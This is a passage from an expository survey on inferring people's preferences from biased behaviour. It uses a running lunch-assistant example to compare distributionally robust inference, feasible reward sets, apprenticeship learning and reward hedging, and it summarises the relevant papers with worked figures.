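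The two methods predicted losses in ten further counties about equally well, so Bayesian averaging had given almost no weight to alternatives that predicted no worse. For hurricanes, the program that received essentially all the weight under averaging was not among those weighted most heavily under stacking. Spreading the weight did not improve accuracy, though, and Bhide and colleagues say their experiments do not show that the weights reflect the true uncertainty. The result also depends on how good and how varied the generated programs are, because the library will lack any possibility that the language model overlooks in all 250 attempts.

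A larger library also needs more priors, and Steel warns that the influence of the priors inside each model does not fade with more data. The library may also hold more explanations that the behavior so far doesn't distinguish, but the assistant can sometimes test an explanation that its library includes. Suppose the assistant tells the diner that the salad bar is open, and assume that a diner who had thought it was closed then chooses like a steady person. If the next advance order is a salad, the assistant with the enlarged library raises P(likes salad) from 0.11 to 0.53. With the original two models, the same order would raise it from 0.0017 to only 0.015.

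## How does distributionally robust inference guard against a whole set of models?

Distributionally robust inference tries to cover every way of behaving within some distance of a starting model, whereas a library of behavioral models covers only the explanations someone has thought of. The method needs no prior over these possible behaviors because it evaluates an estimate by how badly it does in the worst case.

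The observer solves a min-max problem:

min over θ, max over Q in the ambiguity set, of E_Q[loss(θ)].

Here θ is what the observer has to choose, either a reward function or a policy. Q is one possible distribution of behavior, and the *ambiguity set* contains every Q that the observer wants to guard against. The loss measures how badly θ fits. We can picture a game in which the observer picks θ and an adversary then picks the distribution in the set that makes the loss largest. If the true distribution is in the set, the expected loss can't exceed the value of this game. If it is outside, the guarantee says nothing. (Some methods take the worst case over rewards rather than over behavior, as *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does.)

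### Which distributions belong in the set?

Most ambiguity sets contain a *nominal* distribution, the observer's best guess, and every distribution close to it. They differ in their measure of closeness.

| Set | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Total-variation ball | Distributions that change the probability of any event by at most r |
| KL ball | Distributions whose KL divergence from the nominal one is at most r |
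| Wasserstein ball | Distributions that can be reached by moving probability an average distance of at most r |
| Moment set | All distributions that match chosen averages in the data, such as the share of pastries |
| ε-contamination | Mixtures that follow the nominal distribution with probability 1 − ε and any other distribution with probability ε |

The KL ball is one of a family of sets based on *f*-divergences, which average a convex function of the ratio between the new and nominal probabilities. A KL ball excludes any outcome that has zero probability under the nominal distribution, but a Wasserstein ball can include such an outcome if it is near one that the nominal distribution allows. The Wasserstein ball therefore suits a nominal distribution made up of a few recorded choices. An observer can also use several sets at once. For example, *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through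 Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) uses separate radii, called robustness budgets, for transitions and rewards.

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a similar name to distributionally robust inference but draws on a different idea, distributional reinforcement learning, which models the whole distribution of future reward instead of its average.

### How large should the radius be?

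An ambiguity set with a small radius may leave out the truth, while a large radius can make every estimate look equally bad. *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2015) gives a theoretical and a practical way to choose the radius. Inverse optimization is closely related to IRL, but the agent solves a series of separate problems, such as what to buy at today's prices, rather than planning over time. The paper's ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball around the recorded pairs of situations and choices.

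The theoretical radius has two parts. One is a known limit on how far measurement noise can shift the distribution. The other covers sampling error and shrinks as data accumulate, but very slowly when each record has many coordinates. With the simplest Wasserstein distance and more than two coordinates, it shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of records and d the number of coordinates. If ten numbers describe each situation and ten describe each choice, then d = 20, and halving the sampling part takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much data.

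In their experiments, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues therefore chose the radius by cross-validation. They split the data into parts and held out one part at a time. Each time, they fitted the model to the rest at eight radii between 0.0001 and 0.5 and found the radius with the lowest loss on the held-out choices. They then averaged these radii.

Neither method would make the ball large enough to cover temptation. If a salad-lover gives in to pastry at most lunches, the held-out lunches show the same habit as the others, so cross-validation gives no reason to prefer a wider ball. The theoretical radius covers sampling error and bounded noise, but the record of this person's lunches may have neither, and the observer could still misinterpret the behavior it records.

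A set therefore guards against different errors depending on where the observer puts it. A set around the recorded choices guards against a noisy or unrepresentative record, and one around the transition function guards against mistakes about what actions lead to. To guard against mistakes about how people's wants translate into actions, the observer has to put the set around the behavioral model. Researchers have developed many methods that put sets around the data or the dynamics, but sets around the behavioral model seem much rarer.

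### A ball around the recorded choices

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues would ideally minimize the *predictability loss*, which is the squared distance between the observed choice and the nearest choice that is optimal under the candidate objective. Because this is computationally hard even when the agent's own problem is easy, they instead propose the *suboptimality loss*, which is how much worse the observed choice is than the best available one under the candidate objective. If the candidate objectives curve strongly enough around their best points, a bound on suboptimality also bounds the prediction error.

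A variant, the *bounded rationality loss*, forgives the first δ units of suboptimality:

loss = max(suboptimality − δ, 0).

This suits an agent who settles for any option within δ of the best. An observer who doesn't know δ can estimate it together with the objective by finding the smallest δ that accounts for every choice. That works only if there is no measurement noise and the true objective is among the candidates.

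For linear objectives, the min-max problem becomes a convex program that standard software can solve. This holds for the average loss and for *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average over a fixed worst fraction of cases. A related program constructs the worst distribution in the ball, which shows what kind of data would hurt the estimate most. For quadratic objectives, even computing the worst-case loss of a single candidate is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every such problem efficiently. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues therefore minimize an upper bound on that loss. In their experiments, the bound was often exact when the radius was not too large.

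They tested linear objectives on 100 randomly generated problems of each size, with ten noisy choices to learn from. The main alternative minimized the same loss with a radius of zero, so the comparison isolates the effect of the ball. The robust estimate's suboptimality on new data was 12% to 28% lower across all 25 combinations of problem dimensions. Its predictions of the agent's choices improved by less than 10%, and in the problems with 40 or 50 decision variables the two methods predicted equally well to two significant figures.

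When the observer treated the errors as bounded rationality and knew δ, suboptimality fell by 29% to 60%. Some of that gain came from knowing δ, which the competing method didn't use. The competing method still predicted the choices slightly better in almost every case. In another test, the observer's candidates did not include the simulated shopper's true utility function. The best radius was again above zero, so the ball also gave some protection against this kind of error.

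In the tests with suboptimal agents, however, the agent used a random criterion to choose among the options within δ of the best. Its errors therefore had no consistent direction, unlike errors caused by temptation, which always favor pastry.

In the lunch example, the person chose eight pastries and two salads on the spot. Suppose the preferred lunch is worth one unit more than the other. If the person likes pastry, each salad loses one unit, so the average loss is 0.2. If the person likes salad, it is 0.8. If pastry and salad count as one unit apart, an adversary with a radius of 0.1 can change one lunch in ten, which raises the worst-case losses to 0.3 and 0.9. The loss for "likes salad" reaches its maximum of 1 at a radius of 0.2. The loss for "likes pastry" reaches 1 only at a radius of 0.8, where the two tastes tie, so no radius makes salad the better estimate.

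Dong and Zeng (2020), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Inverse Multiobjective Optimization*, extend the approach to people who balance several aims, such as an investor weighing profit against risk. The observer does not know how a person balances the aims, so the loss is the squared distance from the observed choice to the nearest *Pareto optimal* one, meaning a choice that cannot be improved on one aim without doing worse on another. They put the Wasserstein ball around the observed decisions and prove that the estimate's excess loss shrinks to zero as decisions accumulate. The method can handle a diner who cares about both taste and health, but it still treats departures from the best trade-offs as errors around a sensible choice.

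### Maximum entropy is already a robust method

*Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Bashiri, Ziebart and Zhang, 2021) uses a moment set instead of a ball. The learner chooses a policy, and an adversary chooses the demonstrator's policy to maximize the learner's loss. The adversary's policy must match certain averages in the demonstrations, such as a driver's average distance from other cars, but is otherwise unrestricted, so the learner's policy is chosen for the worst case among all the policies that match.

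If the loss is the log-loss and the players choose distributions over whole sequences of actions, the solution is maximum entropy IRL. The intuition is that any pattern the learner adds beyond the required averages is a bet that the adversary can make it lose. The safest forecast is the most random one that matches them, and it has the form

P(sequence) ∝ exp(w · features of the sequence).

The weights w are the Lagrange multipliers of the matching constraints in the min-max problem, and IRL uses them as the reward. Other losses give other forms of entropy, so a designer can choose a loss that reflects which mistakes matter in a task. When Bashiri and colleagues compared four losses in a grid world, one based on the physical distance between positions gave the best policy.

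One standard approach to IRL therefore already makes distributionally robust forecasts. The reward that the lunch assistant infers with it depends on which averages the assistant matches. If it matches the share of pastries among the ten on-the-spot lunches, the forecast is 80% pastry and the inferred reward favors pastry by ln 4, or 1.39 units. This is the best worst-case forecast, but for a tempted salad-lover the reward has the wrong sign. If the assistant has equal numbers of on-the-spot and advance choices and matches only the overall share of pastries, which averages 45% for this person, it infers a preference for salad of 0.20 units. That has the right sign, but the assistant has discarded the evidence of temptation, which was the difference between the two occasions.

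Bashiri and colleagues also made the problem easier to solve. An earlier method represented each player's policy as a mixture of deterministic plans, whose number grows exponentially. Ten states, two actions and five time steps give 2⁵⁰ plans, about a thousand trillion. The new method uses the probability of each state and action at each step, which is only 100 numbers in the same example. When the loss adds up over states and actions, the game becomes a convex problem. In the largest grid they tried, training took 881 seconds instead of 4,970, with almost the same result.

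Bashiri and colleagues then tested the method in a simulator of a three-lane highway, using noisy demonstrations. It did well on the original road and on four new ones, while two of the three older methods in the comparison got worse as the number of demonstrations grew. They explain that more demonstrations made it clearer that the driver was not optimal, which hurt methods that assume an optimal driver. However, the demonstrations came from a maximum entropy policy, and the three older methods did not include maximum entropy IRL. The experiment therefore shows an advantage over methods with a poorer model of noise, but it does not show protection against bias.

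### When the uncertainty is about dynamics

An observer may also be wrong about what actions lead to. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) studies maximum causal entropy IRL when the demonstrator and the learner face different transition functions. It gives a tight bound on how much the mismatch can reduce the learner's performance, and identifies problems with learning a reward under one transition function and optimizing it under another. It also presents a robust version of the method with its own performance bound. Both bounds concern the learner's performance, so they don't contradict Skalse and Abate's finding that a wrong transition function can badly distort the inferred reward. The robust version has a parameter, and overestimating it has different effects from underestimating it.

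More recently, *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (Agrawal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to imitation from a fixed data set. It aims for a policy that still imitates an expert well if friction, mass or some other physical condition changes after training. An adversary chooses a transition function within a total-variation ball, which changes the situations the expert would encounter. Since the learner has data from only one environment, the method rewrites the worst case as a reweighting of those data. Situations that the learner imitates badly, or that lead to such situations, get more weight.

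Small changes in dynamics can add up over time. Agrawal and colleagues show that if each transition distribution moves by at most r in total variation, the discounted frequencies with which the expert visits situations move by at most r/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an r of just 0.01 raises this bound to 1, the largest possible value, so the bound rules out nothing. They therefore add a *balance equation*, which restricts the adversary to frequencies that the expert could produce under some transition function. An earlier method lacked this condition, so it guarded against situations that could never arise.

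*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) uses the same kind of total-variation ball but starts with a pretrained model that can produce many policies, rather than training one from scratch. It searches for the task setting whose policy best matches the expert's under the worst-case transitions. Both methods only copy the demonstrator's behavior, so they would also copy an expert's lapses into temptation.

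The demonstrator's *beliefs* about dynamics are a separate matter, and they bear directly on what the demonstrator wants. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer the reward and these beliefs together. They use a prior with one adjustable number, λ, and find the single most probable pair by maximizing the average over the data of

log P(expert's action) + λ log P(observed next state under the expert's beliefs).

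When λ is large, the observer expects the expert's beliefs to agree with what actually happened, but when λ is small, the observer can explain an action by almost any belief.

When λ is large, the method behaves as if it had an ambiguity set, though it contains no explicit one. Under the causal-entropy model, the log-probability of an action is its value minus the value of the state. Over a demonstration, these terms nearly add up to the reward the expert earned in the real world minus the value the learner could expect in the modeled world. Changing the modeled world to lower that expected value therefore improves the fit. A large λ prevents such changes where there are data but not elsewhere, so the fitted model predicts poor outcomes for untried actions, and the learner plans for the worst dynamics consistent with the data.

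Wei and colleagues illustrate the role of λ in a five-by-five grid where the expert walks to one corner. In their scoring, the true reward puts all its weight on that corner. With λ = 0.001, the inferred reward put a weight of only 0.21 there and gave high rewards to squares well away from it. The inferred beliefs included impossible diagonal moves, mostly toward the goal. The weight on the corner rose to 0.43 with λ = 0.5 and was 0.41 with λ = 10.

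Wei and colleagues also tested two versions of the method on three simulated robots, with three data sets for each. Their algorithms beat the alternatives in six of the nine settings and came very close in two. In the ninth, the data covered few of the situations the expert visited, and they think worst-case planning was too conservative there. These scores measure how well the robots moved, and the experts were not biased humans. They leave finding suitable priors for biased people to future work.

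A large λ is close to assuming rational expectations, as economists do, so the assistant would again misread the diner who thinks the salad bar is closed. With a small λ, a mistaken belief can explain the choice of pastry as well as a taste for pastry can, and the assistant can no longer tell from the data which explanation is right.

### A ball around the steady model

The lunch assistant can guard against misread behavior directly by putting an ε-contamination set around the steady model. In each situation, the person then follows the steady model with probability 1 − ε and does anything at all with probability ε. A pastry-lover takes pastry with a probability between 0.90(1 − ε) and 0.90(1 − ε) + ε. For a salad-lover, the range is 0.10(1 − ε) to 0.10(1 − ε) + ε.

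After three on-the-spot choices of pastry, the case least favorable to "likes pastry" pairs the pastry-lover who takes pastry least often with the salad-lover who takes pastry most often. At ε = 0.3, their probabilities of taking pastry are 0.63 and 0.37. With even priors on taste, P(likes pastry) is at least 0.63³/(0.63³ + 0.37³) = 0.83. The table gives the same calculation for other values of ε, and its last column shows the most favorable case.

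| ε | Pastry-lover, lowest chance of pastry | Salad-lover, highest chance of pastry | Smallest P(likes pastry) | Largest P(likes pastry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.9996 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.9998 |
| 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.015 | 0.99999 |

At ε = 4/9, or about 0.44, the three pastry choices are no longer guaranteed to tell us anything about whether the person likes pastry, because the set includes a pastry-lover and a salad-lover who are equally likely to make them. But the set still excludes the tempted salad-lover, who takes pastry 80% of the time. It includes this person only once ε reaches 7/9, or about 0.78, and at that value P(likes pastry) could be anything from 0.015 to 0.99999.

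Changing the distance measure doesn't help. With total variation, the choices stop being informative at a radius of 0.40, but the set doesn't include the tempted salad-lover until 0.70. With KL divergence, the two radii are 0.51 and 1.36. The steady model's predictions for the two tastes are mirror images, so balls of equal size around them are too. If the set includes a salad-lover who takes pastry more than half the time, it therefore also includes a pastry-lover who takes it less than half the time, and three pastry choices then guarantee nothing about which of them the assistant is watching.

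A smaller ball can do harm because its guarantee may sound stronger than it is. Suppose ε = 0.3 and the assistant sees the person take eight pastries and two salads. If it assumes that the person's chance of taking pastry stays the same throughout, it can "guarantee" that P(likes pastry) is at least 0.95. The calculation is valid for everyone inside the ball, but a tempted salad-lover is outside it, and seeing more of that person's lunches will on average push the bound toward 1.

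A generic ball protects reasonably well against small errors with no particular direction. It handles systematic bias poorly, because to cover a large error in one direction, the observer must allow equally large errors in every other direction.

### Can a structured set be smaller?

An observer who knows something about how people go wrong can build that knowledge into the set, rather than allow for errors in every direction. Agrawal and colleagues' balance equation does this for dynamics by excluding patterns that no transition function could produce. The bounded rationality loss does something similar for behavior by allowing mistakes that lose little reward and penalizing those that lose a lot. That loss doesn't help in the lunch example, though. A tempted salad-lover gives up a full unit of reward by taking pastry, so δ has to be 1, and then every choice is acceptable for either taste.

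A better structure takes into account which way the bias pushes and when it occurs. Suppose people follow the steady model when they order in advance. On the spot, they may feel a pull toward pastry, but never toward salad. The pull can have any strength up to 7/9, the value needed to include the tempted salad-lover. A salad-lover's chance of taking pastry on the spot is then between 0.10 and 0.80, and a pastry-lover's is between 0.90 and 0.98. The next table compares this set with the generic one at the same ε.

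| Choices so far | P(likes salad), generic set | P(likes salad), structured set |
|---|---|---|
| Three pastries on the spot | 0.00001 to 0.98 | 0.001 to 0.41 |
| The same, plus two salads in advance | below 0.00001 to above 0.99999 | 0.08 to 0.98 |
| The same, plus four salads in advance | below 0.00001 to above 0.99999 | 0.88 to 0.9998 |

With the structured set, three pastry orders are still some evidence that the person likes pastry, and four salads ordered in advance guarantee a probability of at least 0.88 that the person likes salad. With the generic set, advance orders only widen the range, because a pastry-lover in the set may order salad as much as 80% of the time and a salad-lover as little as 20%. The observer could do better in the long run by discarding models that fit the record badly, because a steady salad-lover orders salad in advance 90% of the time and no pastry-lover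 in the generic set does so more than 80% of the time.

The structured set gives weaker conclusions than the library of steady and tempted models, for which two salads ordered in advance were enough to reach 0.92. But it needs only an upper limit on the strength of temptation, rather than a prior on temptation and an exact strength. Both approaches assume that advance orders reveal what people like. The set therefore excludes a dutiful pastry-lover, who orders salad in advance because it seems proper. Four advance orders of salad from this person would incorrectly produce the same guarantee of at least 0.88.

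## What can be guaranteed without a detailed model of the demonstrator?

An observer who can't describe how people go wrong may still be willing to assume a limit on how much reward they lose through their errors. If the limit is right, conclusions drawn from it hold for steady, tempted and dutiful people alike. Another approach is to guarantee only that the learner does about as well as the demonstrator, which requires neither interpreting the demonstrator's behavior nor assuming anything about their rationality.

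### From a declared loss to a set of rewards

A *feasible reward set* contains every reward function compatible with the data and with the observer's assumptions about the demonstrator. Observers have usually assumed that the demonstrator is optimal or follows one of the standard noise models. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume only that the observer can state, for each demonstrator, an upper limit ε on the reward it loses compared with the best policy. The set then contains every reward function under which the demonstrator loses at most ε.

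This condition is linear in the reward. Let d(s, a) be the discounted share of time that the demonstrator spends taking action a in state s. The demonstrator's reward is the sum of r(s, a) d(s, a), so losing at most ε means that

Σ r(s, a) [d′(s, a) − d(s, a)] ≤ ε

for every d′ that some policy could produce. Nobody could list all of these inequalities, but linear programming duality replaces them with one unknown value per state, one inequality per state and action, and one per demonstrator. Standard software can then search the set. Kim and colleagues also require the scores to be non-negative and to add up to 1, because otherwise scaling the reward down would bring any loss below ε.

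In the lunch example, let x be pastry's score minus salad's, which ranges from −1 to 1. A person for whom salad is worth one unit more has x = −1. The tempted salad-lover takes pastry at 80% of on-the-spot lunches. On average, this loses 0.2x per lunch if x is positive and 0.8|x| if x is negative. We can treat the same person's advance orders, 10% of which are pastry, as coming from a second demonstrator with the same taste.

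| Choices observed | Declared ε | Feasible values of x |
|---|---|---|
| On the spot | 0.8 | −1 to 1 |
| On the spot | 0.2 | −0.25 to 1 |
| In advance | 0.1 | −1 to 0.11 |
| Both | 0.8 and 0.1 | −1 to 0.11 |
| Both | 0.2 and 0.1 | −0.25 to 0.11 |

This person actually loses 0.8 per on-the-spot lunch. An observer who declares that figure learns nothing from those lunches, since every x remains feasible, but the advance orders then exclude almost every preference for pastry. The observer has to know that the person loses more through errors on the spot than in advance, but not which option is tempting. This assumption is still normative, because it excludes the dutiful pastry-lover, who loses 0.9 on each advance order.

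### How much do several demonstrators narrow the set?

Every new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the joint set never grows. Kim and colleagues prove that it strictly shrinks if the new demonstrator spends a share α of the time on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited and has a declared level below α/n, where n is the number of pairs already visited. This condition is demanding. If 100 pairs have already been visited and the new demonstrator spends half the time on new ones, the declared level must be below 0.005. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and an appendix gives the exact condition.

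They also measure how close the remaining rewards come to those that make the truly best policy optimal. This measure, the *gap*, is the most that policy could lose under any reward still in the set. One theorem bounds the gap by a demonstrator's distance from the best policy plus that demonstrator's ε. The distance is the sum of the differences in d(s, a). The bound also holds for a weighted mixture of demonstrators. The advance orders are at a distance of 0.2 from always choosing salad and have ε = 0.1, so the bound is 0.3. The actual gap is 0.11.

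A second theorem does not require a near-optimal demonstrator. A reward is misleading here if the truly best policy loses more than δ under it. The theorem supposes that, under some other reward for which that policy is optimal, one of the demonstrators loses between ε − δ and ε, and that this demonstrator trails the policy by even more under the misleading reward. Under the misleading reward, the demonstrator then trails the policy by more than ε − δ, and the policy trails the optimum by more than δ, so the demonstrator loses more than ε in total. This violates the constraint and excludes the misleading reward. If such a demonstrator exists for every misleading reward, the gap is at most δ. The argument can fail when ε is very large, because no demonstrator may then lose as much as ε − δ.

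Kim and colleagues tested this in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. Under the reward their method chose, the truly best policy lost 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with all twenty. Under the reward from a maximum entropy method, it lost 0.564 with one and 0.550 with all twenty. In a second test, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools, and a small language model learned to score responses. With their method, the model scored the correct response above a near miss 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% with the maximum entropy method.

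These demonstrators were ignorant of different things, and at least one of them knew the answer for every portal or tool. Observing more colleagues doesn't give the assistant this coverage if they all give in to pastry on the spot.

### What if a declared level is too optimistic?

Both theorems assume that the declared levels do not exclude any of the target rewards. An observer who declares 0.2 for the on-the-spot lunches instead of 0.8 breaks this assumption. The resulting range for x in the last row of the table, −0.25 to 0.11, looks like precise knowledge that the person hardly cares about lunch, but it excludes the true value, −1.

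The observer can't detect the mistake from the constraints alone, because a reward that scores everything equally satisfies all of them, even at ε = 0, so the set is never empty. A contradiction can appear only if the observer also assumes that the person has a clear preference. Suppose x must be either 1 or −1. The on-the-spot lunches with ε = 0.2 then leave only 1, and the advance orders leave only −1. No value satisfies both, so the observer can tell that something is wrong.

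When the levels are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with mild ones and lowering them gradually while monitoring validation performance and constraint violations. They leave better ways of choosing the levels to future work. If the lunch assistant relied on validation, it could lower ε below the true 0.8, because the held-out lunches show the same temptation as the rest.

### Which reward in the set should the assistant use?

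A correct set can still contain very different rewards. Kim and colleagues choose the reward that most clearly separates the average demonstrator from a baseline policy they assume is worse, such as acting at random. For the tempted salad-lover observed only on the spot, this rule picks x = 1, which is the opposite of the right taste, even though the set contains the right one.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make the choice depend on how the reward will be used. They describe each use by a set of possible answers and a loss for each answer under each reward. The robust answer has the smallest worst-case loss over the feasible set. They call this loss the *uninformativeness* of the data for that use, and a large value means the data can't support a guarantee.

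Suppose the assistant has to estimate x. With both kinds of lunch and correct levels, x lies between −1 and 0.11, so the robust estimate is −0.44 and the error is at most 0.56. With only on-the-spot lunches and ε = 0.8, the estimate is 0 and the error could be as large as 1, so the assistant knows it has learned nothing. With ε = 0.2, the same lunches give an estimate of 0.375 and an error bound of 0.625, but the actual error is 1.375.

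Lazzati and Metelli's framework covers many kinds of feedback, including a demonstrator with a declared suboptimality. When the answer is a policy and the loss is its regret, the rule becomes minimax regret. When the answer is a reward function, the robust choice may lie outside the feasible set. For instance, if x can be only 1 or −1, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 0, which matches neither person's taste. Whether the robust answer can be computed efficiently depends on the use. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better one policy is than another, with guarantees on how much data and computation it needs.

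The same two researchers take a less cautious approach in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. They minimize the average loss over the feasible set, arguing that using an arbitrary member is too optimistic, while planning for the worst member can be too conservative and hard to compute. A policy's total reward is linear in the reward function, so its average loss over the set is a constant minus its total under the average reward. Planning once with that average, the set's *centroid*, therefore minimizes the average loss.

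An average depends on how we weight the rewards. The usual choice, equal weight for every reward in a cube, makes some policies more likely than others before we see any data. Lazzati and Metelli construct bounded sets that remove this bias and derive formulas for the centroids under the three standard behavioral models. They assume the right model is known, so the centroid averages only over rewards that this model can't distinguish. A tempted person's behavior would distort the centroid as much as it would distort the estimate from any other method based on that model.

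### A promise to do as well as the demonstrator

The second approach began with *apprenticeship learning*, in which a learner tries to act well under an unknown reward by watching an expert. An early method by Abbeel and Ng matched the expert's average features, such as how often a driver changes lanes. If the reward is a weighted sum of those features, matching them guarantees that the learner performs nearly as well as the expert, but if the expert performs badly, the learner will too.

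Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, turn the problem into a game. The learner picks a policy, and an adversary picks non-negative feature weights w that add up to 1. The learner solves

max over policies, min over w, of [w · μ(policy) − w · μ(demonstrator)],

where μ is the vector of expected discounted feature totals. The value of this game is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it stays the same if the adversary moves first, and then the learner can simply use the best policy for the chosen weights, which can't do worse than the demonstrator.

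Their algorithm begins with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It then shifts weight toward the features on which that policy does worst relative to the demonstrator, and repeats. The result is a random choice among the policies it found. With high probability, it earns at least the demonstrator's reward plus the value of the game, minus a small error, for any true weights in the class. The number of rounds and the number of demonstrations that are enough for this guarantee grow only logarithmically with the number of features. The proof makes no assumption about why the demonstrator acts as they do.

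Suppose the lunch assistant uses two features, one for pastry and one for salad, and observes the on-the-spot choices of someone who prefers salad but is tempted by pastry. The policy that solves the game orders pastry 80% of the time. This policy meets the guarantee, but the person loses 0.8 per lunch, the same as before.

The learner can outperform the demonstrator when the designer knows which features increase the reward. Suppose the person's reward depends only on health and freshness and increases with both. If salad scores higher on both, the learner will order salad every time. This improvement comes entirely from the designer's assumptions about the features, since the demonstrator's choices suggested a preference against salad.

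Matching totals also requires knowing how often the demonstrator reaches each state, which a data set may not reflect. In *ROIL*, Doko, Yang and colleagues (2024) show that two popular methods can fail to recover a policy even when the data include the demonstrator's action in every state. Their method minimizes the learner's worst shortfall against any policy that agrees with the recorded actions, under any reward in the class. The worst reward always lies at a corner of the allowed set, and the number of corners grows only in proportion to the number of features, so a linear program of manageable size solves the problem. The method can also discard rewards under which the demonstrator loses more than a set amount, the same kind of constraint that Kim and colleagues use.

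### Hedging over rewards without seeing any

A math question may have millions of correct solutions that differ only in wording. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study a learner that sees one correct answer to each training question and must give any one correct answer to each new question. They treat supervised fine-tuning of language models as an instance of this problem. Fine-tuning normally maximizes the likelihood of the demonstrated answers, which works if the demonstrator's way of choosing among correct answers belongs to a small known class. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the rule for what counts as correct belongs to a small class, and they let the demonstrator choose among correct answers in any way. They prove that, for an optimal demonstrator, this assumption is strictly weaker and likelihood maximization can fail under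 it.

Their method's expected loss relative to an optimal demonstrator shrinks in proportion to log|R|/m, where m is the number of demonstrations. Adapting Syed and Schapire's method would give a loss proportional to the square root of that quantity. Halving the loss takes twice as many demonstrations at the first rate and four times as many at the second. If the demonstrator is suboptimal by Δ on average, the bound gains a term proportional to √(Δ log|R|/m), so it moves smoothly from the fast rate to the slow one as Δ grows.

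The logarithm comes from a voting argument. The learner starts by giving each candidate reward in R an equal share of a total weight of 1. For each question, it chooses the answer that the largest weight of candidates counts as correct, then sees the demonstrator's answer. It deletes every candidate that counts the demonstrator's answer as wrong, and doubles the weight of every candidate that accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects the learner's. The learner's answer had at least as much weight behind it as the demonstrator's, so doubling adds no more weight than was deleted with the candidates that accepted only the learner's answer. The total weight therefore never rises. If the demonstrator is optimal, the true reward is never deleted, and its weight doubles whenever the learner is wrong. That weight starts at 1/|R| and can't exceed 1, so the learner makes at most log₂|R| mistakes,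 even though it never finds out which answers were mistakes.

*Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) extends the argument to continuous classes of rewards. It is a recent single-author preprint, so its results deserve some caution, though the central proof is short. A continuous class has infinitely many members, so the learner approximates it with finite grids of accuracy 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Each grid point becomes a voter that accepts any answer whose loss appears smaller than the grid's accuracy. The voters from all the grids vote together, with the coarsest grid holding half the initial weight, the next a quarter, and so on.

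On each grid, some voter is close enough to the true reward that an optimal demonstrator never eliminates it. That voter's weight doubles whenever the learner's true loss exceeds twice the grid's accuracy. This limits the number of losses above 1/2, above 1/4 and so on, all at once. If the reward has d parameters, adding up these limits bounds the total loss by a multiple of d, however many rounds follow. For a linear reward with ten parameters and finite menus, the total stays below 48 times the largest possible loss in one round. With a single grid, the bound would grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Dewasurendra also proves that for some classes any learner must lose at least d/2, so the dependence on d can't be improved in general.

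Deletion is too harsh when the demonstrator makes mistakes, because one pastry chosen by a tempted salad-lover would permanently eliminate the true taste. A softer version reduces a voter's weight by a fixed fraction when the voter rejects the demonstrator's answer and raises it when the voter rejects the learner's. The bound on total loss then gains a term proportional to the demonstrator's cumulative loss, with a factor of about 7.7 in the basic version at the setting used in the experiments. A finer version brings the factor as close to 1 as desired but makes the term in d larger. Over 100 on-the-spot lunches, the tempted salad-lover loses 80 units out of a possible 100. The basic bound then exceeds the worst possible loss, and even the finest version cannot guarantee a loss below 80.

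Computation is another obstacle, because over T rounds the number of voters can grow like T raised to a power proportional to d. Dewasurendra gives an exact polynomial-time algorithm for rewards that lie along a one-dimensional curve. One example is a two-dimensional taste of known strength but unknown direction, for which the running time grows with the menu size and the square of the number of rounds.

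In a test of that case on movie ratings from ten users, the learner's average total loss over 256 rounds was 3.53, compared with 14.82 for the demonstrations it learned from. This is encouraging, but the "true" taste was a model fitted to the same users' ratings, so the demonstrator's errors were the parts of the ratings that the model didn't explain. Those errors were probably less one-sided than errors caused by temptation.

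The learner's vote also need not correspond to any single reward function. The learner can choose well without estimating what the person wants, which was the original purpose of IRL. Abdel Sadek and colleagues find a similar limit for demonstrators whose average regret shrinks toward zero as they learn. An observer who always guesses that the demonstrator's latest action is the best one loses, in total, at most one unit more than the demonstrator does, or at most one unit more per state when there are several states. But no method can reliably recover the reward function from such a demonstrator, because a demonstrator who learns to choose the best action reveals little about the value of the others.

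### Asking for help when the models disagree

An imitator can also consider many models of the demonstrator and act on its own only to the extent that they agree. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) describe an imitator that starts with a prior over models of what the demonstrator would do and uses no reward function. After each demonstration, it updates its posterior and keeps the most probable models. A model stays if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The imitator takes each action with a probability equal to the lowest that any of these models assigns to that action. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

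After the three pastries, and with α = 0.01, the lunch assistant would keep every pair except the steady salad-lover.

| Next lunch | Orders pastry | Orders salad | Asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the spot | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| In advance | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

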